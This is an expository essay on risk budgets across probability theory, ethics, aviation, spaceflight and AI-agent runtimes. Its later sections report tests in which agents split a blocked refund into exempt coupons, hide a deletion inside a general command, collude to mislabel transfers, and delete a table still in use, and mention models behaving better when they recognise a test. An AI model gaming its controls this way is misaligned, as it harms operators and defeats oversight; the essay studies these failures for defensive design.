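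He also shows why it matters where we draw the line. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten people. Then a thousand strangers may each do so, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. It then seems that one person may take all thousand risks, whether over a lifetime, all at once, or by pressing a single button. A few more small steps lead to killing ten named people for certain to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from a thousand separate choices to one choice with the same effects.

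Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) also defends a threshold against Jackson and Smith, and works such as Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) have continued the debate. But a defence that simply ignores risks below a threshold faces a further difficulty. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) describes two commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If the second's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. If commanders may ignore any possibility below 0.3%, only the second may fire.

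A running budget avoids this problem because it adds the two chances together and deducts 0.4% in both cases. But an engineer could easily reintroduce the problem by exempting very small risks to save effort. If actions with a risk below 0.001% are exempt, a system can take 100,000 of them at 0.0009% each and have a 59% chance of failure without using any of its budget.

Huemer prefers to give the ban a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of breaking it. If killing an innocent person is as bad as 50 other deaths, each shooting has an expected badness of 4.5 deaths and saves ten people. Shooting both skiers doubles both figures, so the answer is the same whether you shoot one skier or two, and whether you use one bullet or two. This is the penalty from the second view, and it doesn't require deciding which actions belong together. But the ban is no longer absolute, because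 you may now knowingly kill one innocent person to save 51.

Another option is to put a ceiling on the combined value of minor goods. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn suggest this in *Absolutism and its Limits* for comparing a risk to someone's life with any number of small ailments. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, also use a ceiling, according to Barrington. Suppose that curing headaches, however many, is never worth more than 1% of a life. Curing a huge number might be worth 0.95% of a life and justify a 0.9% risk of killing someone. Doing the same for a second group would double the risk to about 1.8%, but the total benefit would stay below 1% of a life. The ceiling therefore produces something like a shared risk budget without anyone imposing one. But the second group's headaches count for almost nothing because the first group's have been cured, which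 is hard to explain to the second group. The ceiling also doesn't help in the skiers' case, because the lives of the people below them are not minor goods.

For an engineer, the most useful idea in this debate is that a budget should cover all the risks to whatever the bound was meant to protect. All of a rover's drives belong in one budget because there is only one rover to lose, no matter how many operators plan the drives or whether they divide the mission into separate files. If each passenger has accepted a personal limit, the airline should keep a budget for each passenger, so that someone who flies every week doesn't get a new allowance on every flight. The airline also needs a limit on total expected deaths, because a million passengers can each be within their personal limit while the airline is almost certain to kill some of them.

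## Whether the probabilities are good enough to divide

Every method so far adds up probabilities that someone has to supply. If the true risk at each step is three times the estimate, a plan with a computed risk of 1% can have a true risk of almost 3%, however well the planner divided the bound among the steps. The planner can't detect the error because it has no other source for the probabilities. The probabilities of rare failures are also the hardest to estimate, since a test campaign of ordinary size usually contains no such failures.

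### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. This doesn't mean that the risk is below 1% with probability 95%, which would also depend on what the engineer had reason to believe beforehand. It means that a system with a risk of 1% or more would produce such a record at most 5% of the time.

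If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a 1% limit.

A user who wants a 1% bound on a whole sequence can therefore ask for about 300 clean runs of that sequence. If the sequence has 100 steps with equal shares, each step may fail 0.01% of the time, and certifying that share by the rule of three requires 30,000 clean trials for each kind of step. If all 100 steps are alike, and failures at different steps are independent, 300 runs contain those 30,000 trials, so the division requires no extra runs. When every step is different, the engineer needs 30,000 trials of each, or 3 million in total, which is equivalent to 30,000 complete runs, a hundred times the original 300.

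The extra trials are only necessary if each step's share has to be verified separately. After 300 clean trials of each of the 100 different steps, the upper limit on each step's risk is 1%, and those limits add up to a useless 100%. But the chance that every step has a clean record is at most e^(−300 × the sum of the steps' risks). If that sum were above 1%, the chance would be below 5%. So 300 clean trials per step are enough to limit the sum to 1%, even though they give only a loose limit for any particular step.

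That smaller set of trials covers only the plan that uses each step once. A planner that can recombine the steps might use one of them a hundred times. If that step's true risk is 1%, the new plan fails 63% of the time. Risk allocation is attractive mainly because the planner can move risk around and assemble new plans, but that freedom requires the 3 million trials.

### Extrapolating from a model

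The planners in the earlier sections avoid these numbers with a model. An engineer measures how far a vehicle usually strays from its path, assumes that the errors are Gaussian, and calculates the probability of a very large error from that distribution. With a few dozen measurements, the engineer can get a figure such as 0.001%, which no practical test could check.

The figure is very sensitive to the measurements. With 30 measurements, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%, and an error of 20% is not unusual. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the estimate, a step with a share of 0.1% has a margin of 2.58 standard deviations instead of the planned 3.09, and its risk is 0.5%, five times the share. At a step with a share of 0.001%, the margin shrinks from 4.26 to 3.55 standard deviations, and the risk is 19 times the share.

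An error in the estimated standard deviation matters more when the planner divides the bound among more steps. If the planner divides a 1% bound equally and sets one-sided Gaussian margins, but the true standard deviation is 20% larger than it assumed, the risks add up to 5% over ten steps and 19% over 1,000 steps. Because Gaussian tails fall off quickly, the margins grow slowly with the number of steps, but a small mistake in the margin multiplies the risk.

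Simulations like the obstacle test with six failures in 10,000 runs can't reveal such a mistake, because they draw disturbances from the same model used to make the plan.

### Optimisation favours the underestimates

A planner that optimises selects actions with low estimated risk, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. The errors therefore don't average out, which makes them more harmful.

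Suppose a rover can take any of ten routes, each with a true failure risk of 1%, and engineers test each route 100 times. Each route has a 37% chance of a clean record, so there is a 99% chance that at least one has no failures. The planner picks a route with no failures and records its risk as zero. The estimate for any single route is right on average, but the estimate for the chosen route is nearly always too low. Smith and Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

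Risk allocation makes the effect worse because a low estimate also frees part of the risk bound. If a planner estimates that a route has no risk, it gives the unused share to another step, where it passes closer to a wall. The true total then exceeds the bound because of both the underestimated risk on the chosen route and the extra risk taken at the other step. Equal shares prevent the second error, so they may be better for a planner with poor estimates, even without the 7% to 8% that optimised shares saved in the p-Sulu tests.

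Upper limits from the rule of three can also be too low for the actions a planner chooses. If 100 different actions each have a true risk just above 0.01% and each is tested 30,000 times, each has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. At least one will almost certainly pass, and the planner may choose exactly those that do. To have 95% confidence in all 100 limits at once, the engineer can apply Boole's inequality to the confidence levels and allow each limit a 0.05% chance of being wrong. Each action then needs about 76,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000.

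A less demanding remedy is to test the finished plan again on fresh data, since the bias comes from using the same data to choose the plan and to estimate its risk. Three hundred new runs of the chosen plan without a failure support a 1% limit, no matter how the planner found it. Another remedy is to pull every estimate towards a typical value before optimising, pulling hardest on those based on the fewest trials. This requires some idea of what is typical, which may not be available for a new kind of system.

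### Planning for a whole set of distributions

Instead of trusting one model, the planner can require the chance constraint to hold for every probability distribution in some set. Geng and Xie call this an *ambiguous* chance constraint, and it is also known as a *distributionally robust* one. With 𝒫 for the set, the requirement at step k is

$$\Pr_{P}(x_k \in X_k) \ge 1-\delta_k \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

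The cost depends on how large the set is. A cautious engineer might trust only the mean and the standard deviation σ of the error and assume nothing about the shape of its distribution. Let Y be the error towards the wall, with mean zero, and let t be the margin. For any positive b, the quantity (Y + b)²/(t + b)² is at least 1 whenever Y reaches t, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least the probability of hitting the wall. That average is (σ² + b²)/(t + b)², and the best choice of b, which is σ²/t, gives

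$$\Pr(Y \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

To keep this at or below δ, the margin must be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. The next table compares that margin with the Gaussian margin and with the margin for a smaller set, which contains only Gaussian errors whose standard deviation is at most 20% above the estimate. All margins are in estimated standard deviations.

| Risk share | Gaussian, σ known | Gaussian, σ up to 20% larger | Any shape, mean and σ known |
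|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.79 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.71 | 31.6 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 5.12 | 316 |

A planner can protect against a wrong standard deviation by adding a little to the margin, but protecting against every possible shape of distribution takes a margin so large that few vehicles would have room for it. That margin also grows faster when the bound is divided. If a planner splits 1% equally among ten steps, the Gaussian margin grows by a third, while the margin for any shape more than triples.

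The last column allows for some very strange errors. For a 0.1% share and a standard deviation of one metre, the worst case is a vehicle that stops three centimetres short of its target 999 times in 1,000 and overshoots by almost 32 metres the other time. An engineer who knows that the errors come from many small gusts can rule this case out. But a vehicle whose navigation software occasionally picks the wrong landmark might behave in roughly that way, and the Gaussian margin would offer it little protection.

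Other sets limit how far the true probabilities may be from the estimated ones. Suppose the engineer trusts every estimate to within 0.2 percentage points. A step with a share of 1% must then have an estimated risk of at most 0.8%, which is only slightly stricter. A step with a share of 0.1% has no acceptable plan, because even if its estimated risk is zero, the true risk could be 0.2%. Geng and Xie add that ambiguous constraints are generally harder to solve than ordinary ones.

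### Planning from samples

The *scenario approach* does not need a formula for the distribution. The planner draws N random samples of everything that is uncertain, such as the gusts over a whole flight, and looks for the best plan that succeeds in all N of them. A sample can cover the entire sequence, so this method handles the joint constraint directly, without risk shares. The samples can come from records of real flights instead of a model.

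The cheapest plan that survives N samples may still fail in the next one, and the planner has chosen it with those samples in view, which invites the optimizer's curse. Campi and Garatti proved how many samples make up for this when the problem is convex. With d for the number of quantities that the planner can adjust and Δ for the risk bound,

$$\Pr(\text{the plan's true risk exceeds } \Delta) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\Delta^i(1-\Delta)^{N-i}.$$

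If the planner can adjust only one number, the right-hand side is (1 − Δ)ᴺ, and the requirement is again the rule of three, about 300 samples for a 1% bound. With ten adjustable numbers, it is about 1,570 samples. A plan of 50 moves in two dimensions has 100 adjustable numbers and needs about 11,700. More adjustable numbers require more samples because they give the planner more ways to fit the plan to chance features of the sample.

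The 11,700 samples are far fewer than 3 million trials, and the result doesn't depend on a Gaussian assumption. But the guarantee applies to the plan as a whole and gives no certified risk for any single step. The problem must also be convex, which excludes obstacles in their usual form, and the samples must come from the same conditions as the real flight. The number of samples grows in proportion as the bound tightens, so a bound of 0.01% would need more than a million. Requiring the plan to succeed in every sample is also somewhat too cautious. With one adjustable number and 300 samples, the plan's true risk averages at most a third of a per cent, when 1% is allowed.

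### How much testing an AI agent needs

There is no accepted equation for how a language model errs, so AI developers have less to extrapolate from than aerospace engineers and depend more heavily on trials. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Kaur works out what can be concluded when the model produces no harmful output in such a test.

The next table gives the numbers of independent clean trials that Kaur calculates for four harm rates. The first column of figures gives the number needed so that a model with the stated harm rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. The second gives the number that shifts the odds tenfold towards a harm rate half as high as the stated one, when only those two rates are compared.

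| Harm rate | Clean record at most 5% likely | Odds shift tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Such suites are good enough for common harms. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench suite, raises the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but raises the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. The first figure supports Kaur's objection to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

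A user who accepts a 1% risk over 1,000 actions and divides it equally needs about 300,000 clean trials for each kind of action (the bottom row). That is three times the 100,000 that Kaur uses as an illustrative ceiling on feasible testing. Anyone who wants to count the risk of each action against an agent's total limit also needs an estimate for each kind of action. If the complete task is tested instead, about 300 clean runs would support the same 1% total, provided that the tasks in use resemble those in the test.

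Trials also count for less if they resemble one another. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them tends to refuse the rest. With m prompts in each family and a correlation of ρ within families, the standard correction gives an effective number of trials of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and prefers to model the correlation itself when setting a formal limit. The same caution applies to repeated answers to one prompt. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt from the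 published numbers, but not the rate per response, which is what a user faces.

A clean test record, however many trials it covers, places no limit on the harm rate in real use if the mix of prompts differs, unless someone can show how the two mixes are related. Kaur compared two public test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the suites represent deliberate attacks, which matter more for the worst harms.

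Skilled testers can learn far more from each trial. If an expert's campaign would expose an unsafe model 90% of the time and raise a false alarm on a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur invented the 90% and 10% figures for illustration. To measure the 90% figure, a laboratory would have to run the same campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe, and few laboratories publish such a result. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. If a model recognises the campaign as a test and behaves better during it, a failed campaign is less informative than the formula suggests.

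Kaur's sample sizes follow from arithmetic, but the harm rates are assumptions. The conclusion that current suites are adequate for common harms but not for rare ones therefore depends on which harms turn out to be rare.

### Reusing old evidence about an agent

Developers often change their agents, and it is then unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this for agents whose commands are each scored for risk by a second model. When a score is too high, a gate either ends the run or refuses the command and lets the agent try again.

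If a stricter gate ends the run, the old log is usually enough to evaluate the gate, because it shows everything that happened up to that point. But the log must record when any harm occurred. In one test, the lowest harm rate the researchers could certify for such a gate was 6.4% with a log that recorded harm at every step, and 15.9% with a log that recorded only whether harm occurred at some point in the run. More runs logged the second way would not have eliminated the difference.

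If the gate refuses the command instead, the log doesn't show what the agent would do next. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 runs of an agent that carried out tasks in an isolated computer system, where harm meant breaking a stated policy. They decided beforehand to approve a gate only if the evidence showed a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%. From the log alone, they could only place the harm rate between 24% and 35% for one gate and between 10% and 45% for another, so they couldn't decide on either gate.

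They then restored the saved state of the system just before each blocked command and reran only those runs. The predicted harm rates were 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. The rule rejected the first gate and approved the second, as it did on the live results. With the log already available, the reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

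The paper also proves a lower limit on the number of trials, which extends the rule of three to systems that sometimes fail. Let q be the true harm rate and q* the ceiling. Let α be the accepted chance of certifying a system that is not below the ceiling, and β the accepted chance of failing to certify one with the harm rate q. A live test then needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,\,q^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

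independent runs. With q = 0, β = 0, α = 5% and a ceiling of 1%, this gives 298, which is the rule of three. If the agent has a true harm rate of 0.5% and the tester accepts a β of 10%, the minimum is about 1,540 runs. For a ceiling of 0.01% and a true rate half as high, it is about 155,000. An agent that is only moderately safer than its limit is much harder to certify than one that never fails.

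Rerunning from saved states takes fewer trials, but the results are reliable only if the restored system behaves like the original. If the log leaves 40% of runs open and the harm rate estimated from restored runs may be off by two percentage points, the overall rate could be off by 0.8 points. No number of reruns can then certify an agent whose harm rate is only half a point below its ceiling. The robust constraint above had the same problem, with no acceptable plan when a share was smaller than the error in the estimates.

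Another experiment shows how hard it is to measure the risk of a single step separately. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second took over its files for up to eight more. When Zhao and colleagues tested the second agent from a clean start, its harm rate was 17.8%. When it took over from the first agent, the rate was 11.5%, because the first agent had changed the files it read. Testing the second agent from the state saved at the handover gave about 11.8%, close to the actual rate. The clean test overestimated the risk here, but in another setting it could just as well underestimate it.

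Both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as independence would predict. Boole's inequality still holds, but a designer who relied on the second agent as a backup and multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the chance of both failing by a factor of four.

When the researchers replaced the model behind the agent, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so none of the old log's results could be carried over to it. A developer who releases a new model every few months may therefore have to collect new evidence each time. The experiments used agents built on fairly small models from one family. The agents were not trying to evade the gate, and the harm rates were mostly between 3% and 30%. The results support the method of targeted reruns, but they don't show that anyone can certify a risk of one in 10,000.

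### Aircraft: a total divided among a hundred assumed failures

Institutions have had to set limits without waiting for such evidence. The best-known example is the rule that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains where the number came from.

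In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that a new design should do no worse. All catastrophic system failures together were therefore to occur less than once in ten million hours. To check a design against this total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

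$$\frac{10^{-7}\text{ per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\text{ per hour}.$$

This is risk allocation with equal shares. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes the figure of 100 conditions as "assumed, arbitrarily". If a modern aircraft had 300 such conditions, all at their limit, the total would be three times the original target. The FAA's guidance also allows a calculated probability up to three times the limit to count as "on the order of" one in a billion, which could triple the total again.

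Nobody can directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years of flying for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Tests can support the rate for each channel, but multiplying the two rates assumes that the channels fail independently. If overheating disables both channels together once in ten million hours, the true rate is about a hundred times the calculated one.

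The regulators know this and do not rely on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, a single failure must not be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Applicants must look for causes that could disable several channels at once, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because safety in service remains acceptable with all these rules applied together.

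The division has lasted for half a century as a design standard, but no one adds up the shares as a budget. The good safety record of airliners can't show that a hundred shares of one in a billion are correct, because the rules about single failures and backup systems may account for most of that record.

Individual estimates can be far off. For the 787's certification, Boeing estimated that a lithium-ion battery would vent smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) counted three cases of overheating cells in less than 250,000 hours, at least 120 times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, the probability of three or more cases in that time would have been about one in 400,000. The board concluded that the calculation, which used failure records of similar batteries, was probably inappropriate.

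Part of the error was that the list of possible failures was incomplete. According to AINonline's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed a short circuit inside a battery cell would make only that cell vent, without causing a fire. Boeing gave no engineering justification for this assumption and did not consider the consequences if it was wrong. The fire on a parked 787 in Boston in 2013 began with a short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells. A robust constraint would not have helped, because it widens the range of probabilities for failures already in the model and can't add a missing failure.

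### Mars and Europa: a total that nobody could calculate

Planetary protection aims to keep microbes from Earth from contaminating other worlds, which could ruin the search for life there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, once set a total acceptable probability of contaminating Mars during its early exploration, to be shared among the missions. In principle, a joint bound was well suited to this problem because all missions, whichever country launched them, risked contaminating the same planet and so drew on the same allowance.

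The division failed because the probabilities were too uncertain. To compute a mission's risk, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board by the chances that one would survive the journey, escape from the spacecraft and grow on Mars. They could count microbes by swabbing the hardware, but nobody could measure the chance of growth because conditions on Mars were barely known. If one biologist puts that chance at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the same spacecraft uses a thousand times as much of the budget under the first estimate as under the second.

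In the 1980s, COSPAR replaced the shared total for Mars with requirements that depend on the type of mission, including limits on how many microbes a lander may carry. Engineers can verify a count of microbes, but they can't tell from it how probable contamination is. For Europa, a moon of Jupiter that probably has an ocean under its ice, COSPAR kept a numerical limit on the probability of contamination. That limit applies to each mission separately, so ten missions together are allowed ten times the risk of one. Calculating the probability still involves estimating the chance that a microbe could grow in a place nobody has sampled.

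### Satellites: a limit on each encounter and none on the sum

Satellite operators usually limit the risk of each event separately. When tracking data predict that two objects will pass close to each other, the operator calculates the probability of a collision and moves the satellite if it exceeds a threshold. This threshold is an individual chance constraint. It isn't derived from a total for the constellation, so there is no division that could fail.

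A threshold that is strict for one satellite is very lax for a large fleet. Suppose an operator ignores any encounter with a collision probability below one in 10,000, and each of its 5,000 satellites has four encounters a year with a probability of one in 20,000. The operator would ignore all 20,000 encounters, and the chance of at least one collision would be about 63% a year, compared with 0.02% for a single satellite.

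Poor tracking data can lower the calculated probability of a collision. Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 10 metres, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the uncertainty in their relative position has a standard deviation of 100 metres in each direction across the path, the collision probability is about 0.5%, and the operator moves the satellite. If the standard deviation is one kilometre, the possible positions spread over a much larger area and the collision probability falls to one in 20,000, so the operator does nothing. Both figures correctly describe what the operator knows. But an operator who applies a threshold to each encounter separately accepts more risk when the tracking is poor, and only a sum over all encounters would reveal it.

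To keep the annual total for those 20,000 encounters at 1%, an operator would have to reduce the average risk per encounter to one in 2 million. That would require many more manoeuvres, unless better tracking showed that most of the encounters were harmless.

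## Whether risk budgets could govern AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can send emails, pay invoices, change databases and book flights, and one company may run hundreds of agents at once. Most controls check each action separately, for example by refusing any payment above $50,000. Like the satellite operators' threshold for each encounter, such a limit does not cap the total risk.

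A risk budget for agents needs a *runtime*, the software that sits between an agent and its tools and carries out the agent's commands. When the agent proposes an action, the runtime estimates how much harm it could do and converts the estimate into a charge against the budget. If enough of the budget is left, the runtime reserves that amount so no other agent can use it, then carries out the action. Otherwise, it refuses the action, replaces it with a milder one or asks a person.

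Two designs from 2026 work this way. Both measure risk as a possible loss, mostly of money, whereas the planners in earlier sections used a probability of failure. This difference affects what the designs can guarantee.

### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes the Actuarial Action Interface, a runtime that treats each action like a small insurance policy. It sorts actions into seven classes by the tool's technical description, so the agent can't choose the label. If the budget can't cover an action, the runtime carries out the safe default for that class instead.

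| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Viewing an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Adding a row to a database | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon below a fixed cap | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Changing an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Deleting a table | Record the proposal in a log |
| Large payment | Refunding more than the cap | Draft the refund for human approval |
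| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass the request to a person |

Actions in the first three classes use none of the risk budget because the operator has approved those classes in advance. An action in the other four uses an amount equal to the estimated extra loss it could cause compared with its safe default, plus a margin for error.

The agent never holds a password for the database or the payment system. When the runtime reserves part of the risk budget for an action, it issues a token that works only for that action, and only if the relevant data haven't changed since the runtime calculated the amount to reserve. A confused or manipulated agent can therefore propose a deletion but can't carry it out alone. A running budget requires the full amount to stay deducted even when nothing goes wrong, so the runtime returns none of it.

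The guarantee is a form of risk allocation. Write L_k for the extra loss from action k, c_k for its charge, H_k for the history up to that point, and α_k for the accepted probability that the charge is too small. If

$$\Pr(L_k > c_k \mid H_k) \le \alpha_k \quad \text{for every } k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k \le \alpha,$$

then Boole's inequality implies that the total extra loss ever exceeds the total charges with probability at most α. The charges never add up to more than the budget, so the extra loss stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − α.

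Chen sets α at 5% and divides it equally among the actions. With 100 actions, each charge can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. An operator who wanted to set such a charge from past losses alone would need about 6,000 comparable cases by the rule of three. Chen has not yet tested whether the charges are as reliable as the proof requires.

The guarantee also covers only losses beyond those of the safe default. Giving a coupon is itself the safe default, so its extra loss is zero by definition, no matter how many coupons the agent gives away.

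### Tests of the priced actions

Chen measured how much of an agent's authority the runtime released at different budgets. Authority here is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the runtime carries out, with more weight on the more consequential classes in most of the tests. The budget needed to release half of it varied a great deal:

| Environment | What the runtime processed | Budget that released half |
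|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Five simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Retail service | 30 recorded runs from a public benchmark | 576 |
| Airline service | 30 recorded runs from the same benchmark | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded sequences of proposals by three models | 6,457 |

(One passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000. But the runtime released 55% at a budget of 8,000, which fits the lower figure.)

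The largest budget is 22 times the smallest, so an operator can't apply the budget for one type of work to another. The ranking seems sensible, since a company can usually recover from a mistaken refund more easily than from a deleted table. The ranking also depends on the loss sizes Chen assumed.

In the refund test, a fixed cap on each action released 75% of the agent's authority and led to an average loss of $287. A risk budget of 700 released 77% and led to a loss of $147. This is the paper's best evidence that a risk budget can do better than a simple cap, though it comes from five scripted scenarios.

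When one action uses most of the budget, a small increase in the budget can remove nearly all of the protection. In the database test, the charge for deleting a table was about 6,400. With budgets up to 6,250, the agents deleted nothing and the average loss was at most $227. With a budget of 6,500, only 4% higher, 53% of the sequences included a deletion and the average loss was $947, about the same as without the runtime. The guarantee still held, because $947 is far below 6,500.

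Chen then let three language models act on a live test database. With a budget of 500, the runtime prevented all losses in 30 runs. On one task, each model also had five runs with a budget of 6,500. The two OpenAI models deleted a table that was still in use in every run. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in only two runs, because it never proposed the deletion in the other three. The same budget can thus lead to different amounts of harm, depending on the model.

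Agents can also try to avoid the charges against a risk budget. A $500 refund had a charge of 675, so a runtime with a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same $500 at no charge, because each was small enough for the pre-approved class. If a budget exempts very small risks, they can add up to a large risk that it doesn't count.

A revised version adds up all payments to the same customer over a period and charges 1.5 times whatever exceeds $50. The total charge for the ten coupons is then 675, and the runtime blocks them before paying out the first. In another test, an agent hid a deletion inside a general database command, which lowered the charge from 1,000 to 230. The revised runtime reads the hidden command before setting the charge. These repairs stop the tricks Chen tried, but each was necessary because the original classes had missed something.

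### One budget for many agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies the same idea to a large group of agents that share one budget. The main example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates a total loss of $250,000 over a trading day. When a supplier's price jumps, all 50 agents have a good reason to buy at once.

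The charge for a purchase is based on what the company would lose after cancelling or recovering whatever it can. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average. The charge is the 95th percentile of the loss, which is 52% of the value. The runtime keeps one ledger for each agent, one for each group of agents working on the same process, and one for the whole company. An order's charge has to fit within all three. The runtime checks them and reserves the charge in a single operation, so two agents can't both spend the last $10,000 in a shared ledger.

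When only individual agents had limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, and its average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, the company never exceeded its tolerance, and its average loss was 48% of the tolerance. When Mohammadi increased the number of agents without changing the tolerance, the average loss under individual limits rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Under the shared budget, it stayed at about 48% of the tolerance.

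The figure of 48 times follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because twenty times as many agents lose twenty times as much while the tolerance stays the same. It is a useful warning for operators who add agents without lowering the limit on each one.

Dividing the $250,000 equally among the 50 agents would give each one $5,000, which is too little to place a typical order of $15,000, with its charge of $7,800. A shared ledger avoids this by letting agents that are buying use the budget that the others aren't using. It doesn't optimise the allocation, though, because budget is assigned on a first-come, first-served basis.

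Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. When loss data reached the breaker immediately, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. When the data arrived 50 time steps late, it was 2.2 times the tolerance, because the rush of orders lasted 50 steps and was already over. A ledger that reserves the charge beforehand doesn't have this delay.

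The ledger also limited how much attackers could move by splitting a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders. The full amount went through under individual limits, but the shared budget let through only $459,000, however finely the attackers divided the transfer.

### The cost in refused work

Before the price jump, the shared budget allowed every routine order. During the rush, it allowed only 14% of the additional orders, and once it ran out, even routine orders had to wait until the company renewed it. Some of the refused orders would have been good purchases.

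People can restore part of this work. When a human authority could approve up to 50 further actions in each period, 93% of the orders after the rush went through. This added $75,000 of possible losses, which the runtime recorded separately as risk that someone had chosen to accept. Separate ledgers, which give each group of agents its own limit, also help. When one group tried to use up the budget, separate limits raised the share of another group's work that went through from 48% to 89%.

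An operator who finds the refusals annoying might raise the budget. With a budget of $500,000 and an unchanged tolerance of $250,000, 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Halving every charge has the same effect on the ledger, and 32% of runs then exceeded the tolerance. An oversized budget is visible in the settings, but charges that are too small are harder to spot because the ledger appears to be within its limit. Charges that are four times too high are obvious because the agents can then carry out only 5% of the value they propose.

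### When the prices are wrong

A sudden price jump may also make purchases harder to undo, because everyone is trying to cancel or resell at the same time. In one test, the share of the value that the company recovered fell from 75% to 25% during the rush. The ledger kept charging 52% of each purchase, although the average loss was now 75%. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed it within the limit.

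If the agents used the whole budget on such purchases, the runtime would allow about $481,000 of them and the company would lose $361,000 on average. The charges were right for an ordinary day, but the agents bought most when conditions were worst, just as the delivery vehicle went out mainly on icy days.

The runtime can raise its charges when it detects a rush, but it has to do so almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance. A delay of ten steps was no better than not raising the charges at all.

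Wrong labels are just as harmful. When colluding agents falsely labeled final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi therefore has the runtime assign the labels. If it can't identify an action, it picks the plausible class that uses the most of the risk budget. The labels' accuracy then depends on the people who write and check the list of classes.

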